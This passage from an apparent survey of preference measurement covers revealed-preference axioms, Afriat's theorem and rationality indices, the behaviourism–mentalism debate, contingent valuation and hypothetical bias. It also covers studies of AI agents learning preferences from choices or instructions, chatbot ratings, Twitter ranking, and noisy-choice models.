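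Samuelson began the research programme in 1938 by trying to do without utility. His axiom reproduced most of what utility theory implies about demand, and Hendrik Houthakker supplied the rest in 1950. *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2007) recounts how Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and others extended the approach from shopping to choices from any set of options. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

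### Three axioms

Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears on two trips:

| Trip | Price of an apple, a pear | She buys (apples, pears) | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| Second | 2, 1 | (4, 1) | 9 | 6 |

On each trip she could have had the other bundle and kept 3 in change. Bundle X is directly revealed preferred to Y if she bought X when Y cost no more, and strictly so if Y cost less. X is revealed preferred to Y, without the "directly", if a chain of direct comparisons leads from X to Y. Each of the three axioms forbids a certain kind of contradiction:

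- Weak axiom: if X is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle Y, then Y is not directly revealed preferred to X.
- Strong axiom: if X is revealed preferred to a different bundle Y, by a chain of any length, then Y is not directly revealed preferred to X.
- Generalised axiom: if X is revealed preferred to Y, then Y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to X.

The shopper violates all three. Another shopper, who spends 2 a day on a single piece of fruit, shows why the strong axiom needs chains. On Monday an apple costs 2, a pear 1 and a plum 3, and she buys the apple. On Tuesday a pear costs 2, a plum 1 and an apple 3, and she buys the pear. On Wednesday a plum costs 2, an apple 1 and a pear 3, and she buys the plum. No two of her choices conflict, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But together they imply that she prefers apple to pear, pear to plum and plum to apple, which violates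 the strong axiom.

The generalised axiom allows ties. If apples and pears both cost 1, the bundles (1, 4) and (4, 1) both cost 5. Someone who buys one this week and the other next week violates the weak and strong axioms, although she may find the two equally good. The generalised axiom permits both choices, so it suits a weak order.

### From purchases to a utility function

Afriat's theorem states that a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom of revealed preference if and only if some non-satiated utility function explains it. A function explains the purchases if it gives each bundle bought at least as high a utility as any other bundle the buyer could have had for the same money. "Non-satiated" means that, arbitrarily close to any bundle, there is another that the buyer would like better. This condition is needed because a function that gives every bundle the same utility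 would otherwise explain any purchases.

To find such a function, we look for a utility U and a positive number λ for each trip, such that for any two trips s and t

U(s) − U(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at trip t's prices).

We can think of λ(t) as what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper on trip t. The inequality then requires that bundle s be better than bundle t by at most the worth to her of the extra money s would have cost on that trip. The difference in cost is 6 − 9 = −3 on both trips, so the second bundle's utility must be lower than the first's and the first's must be lower than the second's. No numbers can satisfy both conditions.

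Now suppose she had bought more of whichever fruit was cheaper, (4, 1) on the first trip and (1, 4) on the second. Each purchase would have cost 6 and the other bundle 9. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities. Afriat's function for a apples and b pears is then the smaller of

a + 2b − 6 and 2a + b − 6.

Both bundles she bought score 0. Everything she could afford on the first trip has a + 2b ≤ 6, and everything she could afford on the second has 2a + b ≤ 6, so she could not have afforded a higher-scoring bundle on either trip.

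But the inequalities also hold if U is 1 for the first bundle and 0 for the second, or the reverse. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't show which bundle she prefers, because she could never afford one when she bought the other. The theorem guarantees that at least one ranking fits her purchases, but usually many do.

### How consistent people are

A person's choices either satisfy the generalised axiom or they don't, and one careless purchase is enough for a violation. In 1972 Afriat proposed an index of how serious the violations are. We multiply what the person spent on each occasion by a number e between 0 and 1, and count her purchase as revealed preferred only to bundles she could have afforded with this smaller sum. The index is the largest e at which the generalised axiom holds.

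The shopper spent 9 when the other bundle cost 6. If e is above 2/3, the reduced budget 9e is more than 6, and each bundle is still strictly revealed preferred to the other. At e = 2/3 the reduced budget is exactly 6, so the contradiction becomes a tie, which the axiom allows. Her index is therefore 2/3. Roughly, her choices make sense only if we suppose she didn't mind wasting up to a third of her money.

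Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, calculated the index for 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. Each participant made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts. The computer varied how many points in one account a participant had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, it picked one decision at random and one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the participant received €0.25 for each point in that account. Participants could therefore guarantee their payment for a decision by splitting the points equally, or gamble by putting more in one account.

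The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's violations. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though their 50 decisions made the test stricter. Among the Dutch participants, older people scored about 5 percentage points lower than younger people, and people with low incomes scored about 3 points lower than people with high incomes.

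The researchers then compared the scores with household wealth. When the person who managed the household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and family structure. Adding past income to the analysis hardly changed the result. Choi and colleagues interpret the index as a measure of decision-making skill that also matters outside the experiment. The wealth data fit that interpretation, but they show a correlation across a few hundred households, and something the researchers did not measure could explain both the scores and the wealth.

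### What a perfect score leaves open

A participant who always put all her points in the first account would score a perfect 1, because her choices maximise the points in that account. But both accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever the first was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger payment by choosing the second. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 behaved almost like this.

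To catch such cases, Choi and colleagues added the mirror image of each decision, with the prices and the amounts swapped between the accounts. Only the labels differ, so someone who cares about money should be consistent across the combined set. The average index fell to 0.733. The shopper's two trips are mirror images of each other. If a participant put 1 point in the cheap account and 4 in the one that cost twice as much, that decision and its mirror image alone would limit her index to at most 2/3.

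People may also choose consistently because they follow a rule to avoid thinking about a complicated problem. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking that fits such a person's choices may not be her own. Nora could buy a packet every morning, whatever it cost, spend the rest of her wages with perfect consistency, and still want to quit.

The test can miss odd behaviour too. Suppose someone buys a melon for £3 when an apple costs £1. The next week the melon's price falls to £2 and she buys the apple. Her choices violate none of the axioms, because the test treats the money she spent as all she had, and £1 would not have bought the melon. And if prices never change, someone whose budget grows or shrinks cannot fail the test, whatever she buys.

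A violation is just as hard to interpret. The shopper may have misread a price, her tastes may have changed between trips, or she may have bought the pears for a guest. In the last case, a single ranking could explain both purchases if it took into account whom the fruit was for. The test shows only that her purchases did not come from stable preferences over apples and pears as the observer described them. Separating errors from preferences requires further assumptions.

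What a single choice reveals depends on how we assume people choose. Bossert and Suzumura examine a weak assumption, that people choose something at least as good as a reference option, such as what they already have. On that assumption, someone who swaps her tea for coffee reveals nothing about how she ranks the hot chocolate she passed over.

### Economics without psychology

All these tools work whether or not preferences are something in the mind. In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) argue that economists should leave the mind out of their theories. As Dietrich and List summarise their position, economists should test theories only against choices, and two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. Gul and Pesendorfer also want a theory to represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function. If they are right, a brain scan cannot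 refute an economic theory, just as a study of cats could not refute a theorem about prime numbers (Econlib 2006).

The comparison works only if the two subjects are separate, and Dietrich and List see no reason to keep them apart. Sciences acquire new kinds of evidence as their instruments improve, so even if economists once had only choices to go on, they need not ignore what people say. A theory also need not be about its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots and pans to learn how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical question, which a rule about the form of theories cannot settle. *How mindless is standard economics really?* adds that standard economics already uses evidence other than choices, because it has content that no choice procedure can reveal.

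Dietrich and List distinguish behaviourism, the view that preferences merely redescribe behaviour, from mentalism, the view that preferences are real mental states. They argue for mentalism by analogy with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist, although nobody can observe them directly, because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic decisions require something that plays the part of preferences, so economists should accept that preferences exist too, unless they doubt the theories.

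Experimenters have found gaps and inconsistencies in people's preferences, so some doubt is reasonable. Dietrich and List allow that the theories are simplifications, like a physicist's model of a planet. Their argument therefore gives a reason to believe that people have preferences of some kind, but a much weaker reason to believe that anyone has a complete and transitive ranking.

### The argument from belief

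Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. If preferences are patterns of choice, Sam seems to prefer wasabi to no wasabi, and we should expect Sam to take another spoonful once the jar is labelled. Beck uses this example, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, to show that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believes. Romeo's choice of poison illustrates the same problem. According to this argument, a preference must be distinct from a choice because different preferences, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choice.

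Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, grants part of this. Behaviourists have to accept what Thoma calls a limited mentalism about options. Their descriptions of the options must fit what the person believes about them and include any feature she perceives that would affect her choice. Under such a description, Sam chose to eat something that seemed to be avocado. A preference can still be a choice between options, once we have described them properly.

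Beck objects to the instruction to include whatever would make a difference when describing the options. It would matter to Sam that the paste is wasabi, but not what colour it is. The obvious explanation is that Sam cares about the taste and not the colour. So we need to know what Sam cares about before we can describe the options correctly, which means relying on the preferences that the behaviourist left out. Thoma could reply that we can discover which features make a difference by varying them and watching what Sam does. That would work for colour, but few of the choices that matter most to people recur often enough for anyone to vary them one feature at a time.

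Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, points out another problem with Thoma's proposal. Two friends go to the same pizzeria, one because he likes it best and the other because he wrongly thinks his favourite is closed. Under the proposal they have made different choices, since the first chose from two restaurants and the second from one. But an observer who sees them walk in can't tell this, so we can no longer observe what people choose.

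Both sides may oversimplify belief. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Objects of revealed preference* describes someone who merely suspects that an apple is made of wax. Whether she takes it depends on how strongly she suspects this and how much she would mind being wrong, so a list of her beliefs is not enough. The theory of choice under uncertainty can represent her suspicion as a probability, but the observer then has to describe her act in a way that fits both possibilities, for instance as taking the thing that looks like an apple.

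Schwarz also describes a dilemma about how much detail to include when describing the options. Someone who takes the apple may have wanted to leave the banana for a friend, or may like taking whatever is on the left. If we include everything she might care about, no option ever occurs twice, and we can't compare one choice with another. If we include only the fruit, as economists usually do, we may get her values wrong. Schwarz knows of no good solution. Choices alone can't settle how much detail to include, because we have to decide how to describe the options before we can say whether two choices conflict.

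### Can a preference explain a choice?

Fehige's point about Nora's packet is also an objection to behaviourism in economics, because economists often explain choices by preferences. If someone's preference for falafel is just her choosing it, economists can say only that she ordered it because she ordered it. Nothing causes itself, so a preference that causes a choice must be something other than that choice.

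Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations need not work this way. On a unificationist view, we explain something by showing that it fits a pattern that also covers many other things. A ranking that fits a hundred of her lunches therefore explains something about each of them, even though a single order of falafel explains nothing about itself.

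Other defenders of behaviourism keep causal explanation and argue that one choice can cause another. Beck tests this with someone who chooses coffee over tea, and also chooses a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, as the independence axiom requires. Suppose something jogs her arm and she picks up the tea. We would not expect her to choose the coin toss for tea as well. If we changed her taste in drinks, we would expect both choices to change. So a common cause connects the two choices.

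Another example, which Beck takes from Francesco Guala, is more relevant to finding out what people value. Tony and Vince both refuse to help pay for a Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute, and is sorry there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would not pay even if everyone else did. A behaviourist can distinguish them by what each would do if their neighbours started to contribute. But Tony's regret is evidence of the difference even before anyone contributes, and it is hard to see why it would be if preferences are only patterns of choice.

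### Coffee, tea and hidden causes

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the demand for explanation counts against mentalists. Someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, a theorist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting" and "tea before a meeting". But on the first morning she probably wasn't thinking about meetings. Simpler desires, for the taste of coffee and for steady nerves, explain her choices. Thoma thinks a ranking helps us discover those desires, and does this better if we don't assume that she has the ranking in her head.

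Thoma also sees an advantage in leaving the causes of choice unspecified. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and researchers have applied decision theory to rats and pigeons too. A theory about consistent choice covers all these people and animals, however they arrive at their choices.

Hausman answers that observed choices are no more detailed than desires. Observers see only that a woman drinks coffee one day and tea the next. A theorist who works out that she drinks tea on days with meetings and coffee on quiet days will still be surprised when she drinks tea on a quiet day because her throat is sore. Any ranking of drinks that ignores such circumstances is an idealisation, whether it describes minds or behaviour.

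Beck replies that mentalists can also treat the brain as a black box. On a functionalist account, which Dietrich and List also favour, a preference is whatever state plays the role of a preference, and a theorist need not know how the brain implements it. This still commits the theorist to more than a summary of behaviour. Suppose we see the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. "She always prefers coffee" accurately summarises what we have seen, but it is false as an account of what produces her choices, and it will mislead us when she next has a meeting.

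A behaviourist can say that a person's pattern of choices includes what she would choose on other days. This version of the view is better because otherwise nobody would have preferences between things they have never had to choose between. But Hausman objects that hypothetical choices are not actual choices. Saying that she would choose tea if she believed she had a meeting attributes to her a current disposition that depends on a belief, which Hausman considers a mental preference. He accepts Guala's point that committees, animals and robots can have such dispositions without human minds, so he limits the mentalist account to human preferences.

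The two sides are closer than their labels suggest, since Thoma's behaviourist has to take people's beliefs into account and the functionalist assumes very little about psychology. Okasha (2015) thinks the right interpretation depends on the purpose, because mentalism is better for describing how people choose but behaviourism is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. One reason to treat advice differently is that if utility only represents consistent preferences, advising someone to maximise it is advising her to be consistent, whereas if utility is a quantity in her mind, she can ask why she should maximise it.

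For an observer who wants to learn what Nora values, the claim about evidence matters more than the claim about what preferences are. Someone who thinks her preferences are patterns in her behaviour could still ask her what she would do if cigarettes were harder to get, and treat the answer as evidence about the pattern. But someone who accepts only choices as evidence has to ignore what she told her sister on Sunday, which is the best evidence that Monday's purchase might have been a lapse.

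## Stated preferences and how far they match choices

Nora's statement to her sister is a stated preference, meaning one that a person reports in words, ratings or answers to hypothetical questions. Even economists who distrust such reports sometimes need them, because some of what people value never affects what they buy. Suppose Nora would give up £20 a year to keep oil off a stretch of Alaskan coast that she will never visit. Economists call the value she places on that coast passive use value. She can't buy a clean coastline in a shop, and if the coast stays clean, she has what she wanted whether or not she paid. Economists also need stated preferences to study choices that people can't yet make, such as between treatments that no clinic offers.

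After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, one estimate of the value of the lost recreation days was $4 million. The economist Richard Carson and his colleagues surveyed the American public for the state of Alaska and estimated that people would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill (Carson 2012, *Contingent Valuation*). Exxon settled for roughly that amount. Carson argues that without such a survey, a cost-benefit analysis tends either to leave the coast out, which values it at zero, or to treat its value as infinite, when regulations forbid the damage at any price.

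### How the surveys work

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change and find out what people would pay for it. On Carson's account, a good survey has these steps:

1. The researchers describe a problem and a plan that the government is considering, after trying out the wording on focus groups and in pilot studies. The *Exxon Valdez* questionnaire ran to 39 pages, plus maps and photographs.
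2. They specify a payment that people could not escape if the plan went ahead, usually a tax or an addition to a utility bill.
3. They give each respondent a randomly chosen cost and ask whether she would vote for the plan at that cost.
4. They ask further questions to check whether she believed the description.
5. They estimate what people would pay from how the share of yes votes falls as the cost rises.

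Suppose 60% vote yes at $10, 40% at $50 and 20% at $100. Then about 20% of people would pay at least $10 but not $50, another 20% at least $50 but not $100, and another 20% at least $100. If we count everyone at the lowest amount that fits these answers, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = $32. The true average could be much higher, because the answers set no upper limit on what the people who would pay at least $100 would pay.

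A yes-or-no question gives little information about each respondent, but it also gives her less reason to lie. If she could name any sum, she might exaggerate to get the plan approved. Carson and Theodore Groves showed that, under certain conditions, her best answer is the honest one, as in a binding referendum. She must think that the survey might influence the decision and that the government could make her pay, and her answer must not affect what the government offers her later.

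Discrete-choice surveys suit options that differ in several features. In *Patient preferences for conservative treatment of shoulder pain*, patients chose repeatedly between imaginary treatments described by attributes such as the success rate after six weeks (50%, 70% or 90%). A typical analysis gives each level of each attribute a score, adds up the scores for each treatment, and picks the scores that make the patients' choices most probable. If cost is one of the attributes, the scores also imply the patients' willingness to pay for an improvement. For instance, if raising the success rate from 50% to 70% adds 0.6 to a treatment's score and every extra €10 of cost subtracts 0.2, the improvement is worth €30 to the patients.

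### Saying and paying

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually pay, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that respondents overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The economists Penn and Hu found almost the same gap across 132 studies. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer Spending Surveys May Not Tell Real Story*, Hu thinks the true gap could be even larger, because the "real" spending in such studies often happens in imitation shops.

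The typical gap is smaller than these figures suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35 across 28 studies, so someone who said £27 would pay about £20. A few studies with very large ratios pulled the average well above the median. The gap can also vanish, as it did in *Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* (Aoki and Akai, 2022), where people in Japan were offered mandarin oranges with different carbon footprints. Those who chose for real would pay 0.53 yen to avoid a gram of emissions, and those who chose hypothetically would pay 0.52 yen.

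Researchers have tried to reduce hypothetical bias by warning respondents about it, a method known as cheap talk. According to the Catalog of Bias, one such warning cut what people said they would pay for a faster-acting arthritis treatment from $255 to $35. The drop shows how easily the answers change, but not that $35 is right, since nobody in either group had to pay. The evidence for warnings is mixed. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) looked closely at twelve studies that had tested them, and only three clearly found that they worked. A surer remedy is to draw one of the person's choices at random and make her buy what she chose, but this is only possible for goods that can be sold to her, which excludes things like a clean coastline.

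Carson objects that most experiments on hypothetical bias test the wrong thing, because experimenters repeatedly tell one group that their answers have no effect, whereas good surveyors persuade respondents that their answers have consequences. Donation surveys have a different flaw. Someone who wants a charity to start an appeal does best to promise money and then let others do the giving, so the gap between promises and gifts may reflect strategy.

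Carson and his colleagues compared survey estimates of how much people value goods with estimates from behaviour, including how far people travelled to fish, how much more they paid for houses in pleasant places, and what they spent to avoid pollution. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimates were slightly lower on average, with a mean ratio to the behavioural estimates of 0.89. This is good evidence that careful surveys need not produce inflated estimates. But the comparison can't be made for goods that leave no trace in behaviour, which are the goods for which surveys matter most.

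### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

A second problem is insensitivity to scope, where people give similar answers for very different amounts of a good. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, shoppers in a mall said how much they would pay to save birds from dying in oil. One group considered 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000, and all three named about the same amount. If the answers measured what birds are worth to people, a hundred times as many birds should presumably be worth noticeably more. The shoppers may instead have expressed general concern about oil and wildlife, or named what they usually give to good causes.

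Carson has a simpler explanation. The questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cared about the species rather than individual birds could reasonably have thought the three losses similar. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study in the same kind of setting, with losses of 1% and 10%, people were willing to pay considerably more to prevent the larger one.

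Carson also counted 30 other comparisons in which people did respond to scope. In two large surveys, one about DDT deposits off Los Angeles and the other about the Kakadu Conservation Zone in Australia, respondents would pay almost twice as much for the larger programme. Passing a scope test shows that people value a larger amount of the good more highly, but not that the difference is the right size, so "almost twice as much" could be too much or too little.

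The economist Jerry Hausman (not the philosopher Daniel Hausman) wants a stricter test. Diamond and Hausman's *Contingent Valuation* (1994) argued that answers should add up. If a household would pay $30 to clean one lake and, having paid that, $20 more to clean a second, it should pay $50 to clean both. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed this test. Carson replies that the test is too demanding, because people have to imagine that the first lake is already clean and that they have already paid for it. In one experiment, students' valuations failed to add up even for coffee and pizza. That is a fair defence against the charge that surveys are uniquely bad, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to use the amounts, since it suggests that people's valuations of ordinary goods are unreliable too.

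By 2012, when he wrote *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman had decided that the method was "hopeless". He thinks many respondents have no stable preferences to report and are "inventing their answers on the fly". He would give the studies "zero weight in public decision-making" until researchers solve these problems, and leave the decisions to elected politicians or to experts who calculate the cost of restoring the habitat. Carson answers that this cost is not directly connected to what the public has lost. In his extreme example, the experts' method would allow someone to destroy all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska.

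Carson led the economic part of the government's damage assessment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and Hausman edited a volume of research that Exxon had paid for. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired an expert panel that the US government set up after the spill. The panel took a middle position, concluding that well-conducted studies could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment". The argument over adding up was still going in 2024. Whitehead had objected to other researchers' test, they said his objections contained a dozen mistakes, and Whitehead (2024) replied to them.

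Hausman's worry about invented answers is serious, because some preferences do form during the questioning. But that doesn't make the answers worthless. People who would pay more to protect more of Kakadu are ranking the two programmes sensibly, even if they make up the exact sums. As with Nora's ranking of the canteen meals, the order may reflect a real preference even if the numbers don't.

### Why statements and choices diverge

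When a statement and a choice conflict, either may be the better evidence of what the person prefers. It depends on what went wrong.

| Reason for the conflict | Example | Counts mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A shopper misreads a price | the choice |
| Lack of self-control | Nora buys a packet because of a craving | the choice |
| Nothing at stake | Someone promises £50 that nobody will collect | the statement |
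| Strategy | Someone promises a gift so that an appeal will start | the statement |
| Self-presentation | Nora says what her sister wants to hear | the statement |
| Poor self-knowledge | Someone gives the wrong reason for liking a product | the statement |
| Trouble finding words | Someone knows which gamble she likes but can't describe the pattern | the statement |

People also make some choices to look good, such as buying the ethical brand because a colleague is behind them in the queue. And a lapse of self-control is a reason to discount a choice only if the craving interferes with the person's judgement. Nora wasn't craving a cigarette when she spoke to her sister, so she may have underestimated how much she would enjoy one. Anyone who trusts what she said on Sunday over what she chose on Monday has to assume that she sees her life more clearly when she is calm, which is plausible for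 cigarettes but less so for, say, grief or love.

Poor self-knowledge affects some statements more than others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, review older psychological work on this. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that when people explain their judgements, they often rely on a plausible theory of what should have influenced them. Such an explanation is correct only when the theory is. In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. These findings give us much stronger grounds to doubt a stated reason, such as "I chose it because it was well made", than a stated preference, such as "I liked that one better".

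### Showing an AI system or telling it

Someone who wants an AI system to choose for her can show it her past choices or write it instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two methods with 267 American adults. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, she then spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for her among similar lotteries. Finally, she made 13 new choices herself. For each participant, the researchers set up one agent that had only her first 13 choices and another that had only her instructions, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. Each participant's bonus could depend on either agent's choices or on her own, so she had a reason to take every part seriously.

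Agents given a participant's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of her new ones. Agents given her written instructions predicted 71%, and agents given no information about her predicted 65%. Two well-chosen earlier choices were enough for an agent to predict as accurately as one given the written instructions.

Ellis and Huang think participants mainly struggled to put their preferences into words. When they had Claude write the instructions from each participant's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about as good as using the choices directly. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own. The result shows that written instructions can convey the information in the choices. It is weaker evidence that participants knew their preferences and couldn't express them, because Claude may have seen a pattern in the choices that the participants had never noticed.

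The difference between the methods was largest for people whose choices departed from expected utility in the way Allais described. Each such departure (up to four were counted per person) was associated with a fall of 4.1 points in the accuracy of the instructions, but only 2.6 points in the accuracy of the choices. Among people with no departures, neither method was clearly better. A person who maximises expected utility only has to describe how much she values money, while someone who also cares about certainty has to describe that too.

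Results varied between participants. Choices worked better for 46%, instructions for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. When participants had to pick one of the agents, and one was better for them, 56% picked the better one, which is not reliably different from guessing.

The test favoured choices because it measured success by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. Any habit or mistake in both sets would have helped the first set predict the second. Nora's purchases last month would predict her purchases this month very well, and an agent that had learned from them would keep her supplied with cigarettes. Ellis and Huang note that present bias (giving too much weight to the near future) and the wish to look good could make statements and choices diverge in other settings, and that it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers.

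### General priorities and particular answers

Chen and colleagues used a much larger dataset, from 1,396 people who had talked to AI chatbots in late 2023. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that responses be factual, creative, safe, helpful and so on. The analysis covered seven such attributes. Up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 scored responses from 21 models.

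Participants rewarded features that the questionnaire had not mentioned. Among answers to the same message, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, other things equal. Lists and headings added about two points, and refusals and disclaimers subtracted about two.

The researchers then tested whether people who called an attribute important also gave higher scores to answers that had it. Stated priorities made almost no difference to the scores when the researchers measured the attribute from the text, for example by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety. The priorities did matter when the measure was other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. For instance, people who cared more than others about factual answers tended to give higher scores to models that other participants found factual.

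So the first result doesn't show that people misreported their priorities. Counting cautious phrases may be a poor measure of what they mean by "safe". People also found longer answers more factual and informative, so someone who sincerely asks for facts may reward length without realising it. More specific statements were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones.

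None of this helped much in predicting which of two answers a particular person would score higher. A model that treated everyone alike got 65.8% of pairs right. Adding people's stated priorities didn't detectably improve it. The most useful personal information was specific requests about length and format, which added 0.13 percentage points, while using a better statistical model for everyone added 1.11. A person's earlier scores didn't help noticeably either, although two choices had been enough to be useful in the lottery experiment. Lotteries differ in only a few ways, which the experimenters control, while two answers to a message can differ in hundreds, and most participants had only about six conversations.

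Chen and colleagues call the scores revealed preferences, but a score is also a statement. Participants gave up nothing by scoring an answer, and they knew that researchers would read the score. The study therefore compares what people say in general with what they say about a particular answer. Neither measures which chatbot they would go back to on their own, outside the study.

### What people react to and what they want to see

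Social media companies have a lot of behaviour to learn from. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted actions such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

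The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Users still liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the recent tweets only when the tweets were political, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so its political selections seem to have held users' attention even though users would rather have seen the recent ones.

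Milli and colleagues also re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by what the user said about them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because users had rejected tweets from the other side and tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in the algorithm's selection. A stated preference can therefore be sincere and considered without being fair-minded. But the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already selected, so users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if there had been more of them.

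More recent work suggests that the type of behaviour matters as much as the difference between behaviour and statements. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts they followed tended to match their stated values (average correlation 0.30), but the posts the algorithm promoted from among these tended to conflict with those values (−0.15).

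Likes and reposts also matched people's stated values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats they went slightly against them. People often reply in order to argue, and X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers suspect that this leads the algorithm to show people more of what they object to. They had engagement records for only 149 users, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, the problem is less that the algorithm learns from behaviour than that it counts an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

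### Which evidence to use

Someone's past choices are usually the best guide to what she will do, if the new situation resembles the old ones. They are also a good guide to her preferences if she knew what she was choosing, bore the consequences, and had no particular trouble resisting one of the options.

For things that nobody can buy, surveys may be the only evidence of what people would pay, and whether that evidence is good enough depends on the decision. On the cautious estimate, people would pay $32 each for the plan. Halving that to allow for hypothetical bias leaves $16, so the plan is still worth having if it costs $5 per person. If it costs $25, the plan is worth having only without the halving, and the survey isn't enough to decide.

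Statements also help to interpret choices. A general priority indicates what someone is looking for but not how to recognise it, so a designer who wants to know the right length for an answer should ask about length. When a statement contradicts a choice, a different kind of choice may help to decide between them. If Nora spends £40 on a course of nicotine patches on a quiet afternoon, she is paying for what she told her sister she wanted, and a craving doesn't explain the purchase. Buying the patches would make a lapse the more likely explanation for the cigarettes, though she might also have bought them to please her sister.

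## Inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour

Nora buys cigarettes, which suggests that she prefers to smoke, but she also buys nicotine patches, which suggests that she prefers to quit. To infer her preferences from both purchases, we have to assume something about when people choose what they don't prefer. The simplest assumption is that people make mistakes at random, but less often when they prefer one option more strongly.

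### Choice with noise

AI researchers call the standard model of such slips Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in physics. The probability that a person chooses X from a menu is proportional to exp(βu(X)). Here u(X) is the utility of X to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better options. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. If the menu contains only X and Y, then

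P(X) = exp(βu(X)) / [exp(βu(X)) + exp(βu(Y))].

Dividing by the probability of Y gives the odds of choosing X over Y:

P(X) / P(Y) = exp(β[u(X) − u(Y)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds depend only on the difference between two scores. Doubling β and halving every utility leaves every probability unchanged, so we can set β to 1.

Suppose Nora chooses curry over lasagne on 73 days out of 100, and lasagne over soup on 88 days out of 100. The odds are 73/27 ≈ 2.7 and 88/12 ≈ 7.3, and their natural logarithms are about 1 and 2. If soup scores 0, lasagne scores 2 and curry scores 3. The model then predicts that she would choose curry over soup about 95% of the time, at odds of e³ ≈ 20 to 1.

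These scores show how much more Nora likes one meal than another, as well as their order, although she has not ranked any gambles. The extra information comes from her inconsistency, because if she always chose the meal she preferred, she would pick curry every day whether she liked it slightly more or vastly more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves something similar about people who are still learning what to do. If we assume only that a learner's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero, we can infer her best action in each situation from her behaviour, but in general not how she ranks the other actions.

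*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) recounts how economists and AI researchers arrived at this model separately. Economists usually assume that the person knows something the observer doesn't, so a good choice looks random to the observer. AI researchers more often treat the randomness as error. Both interpretations use the same formula, so Nora's 27 days of lasagne could be mistakes or days when she really wanted lasagne.

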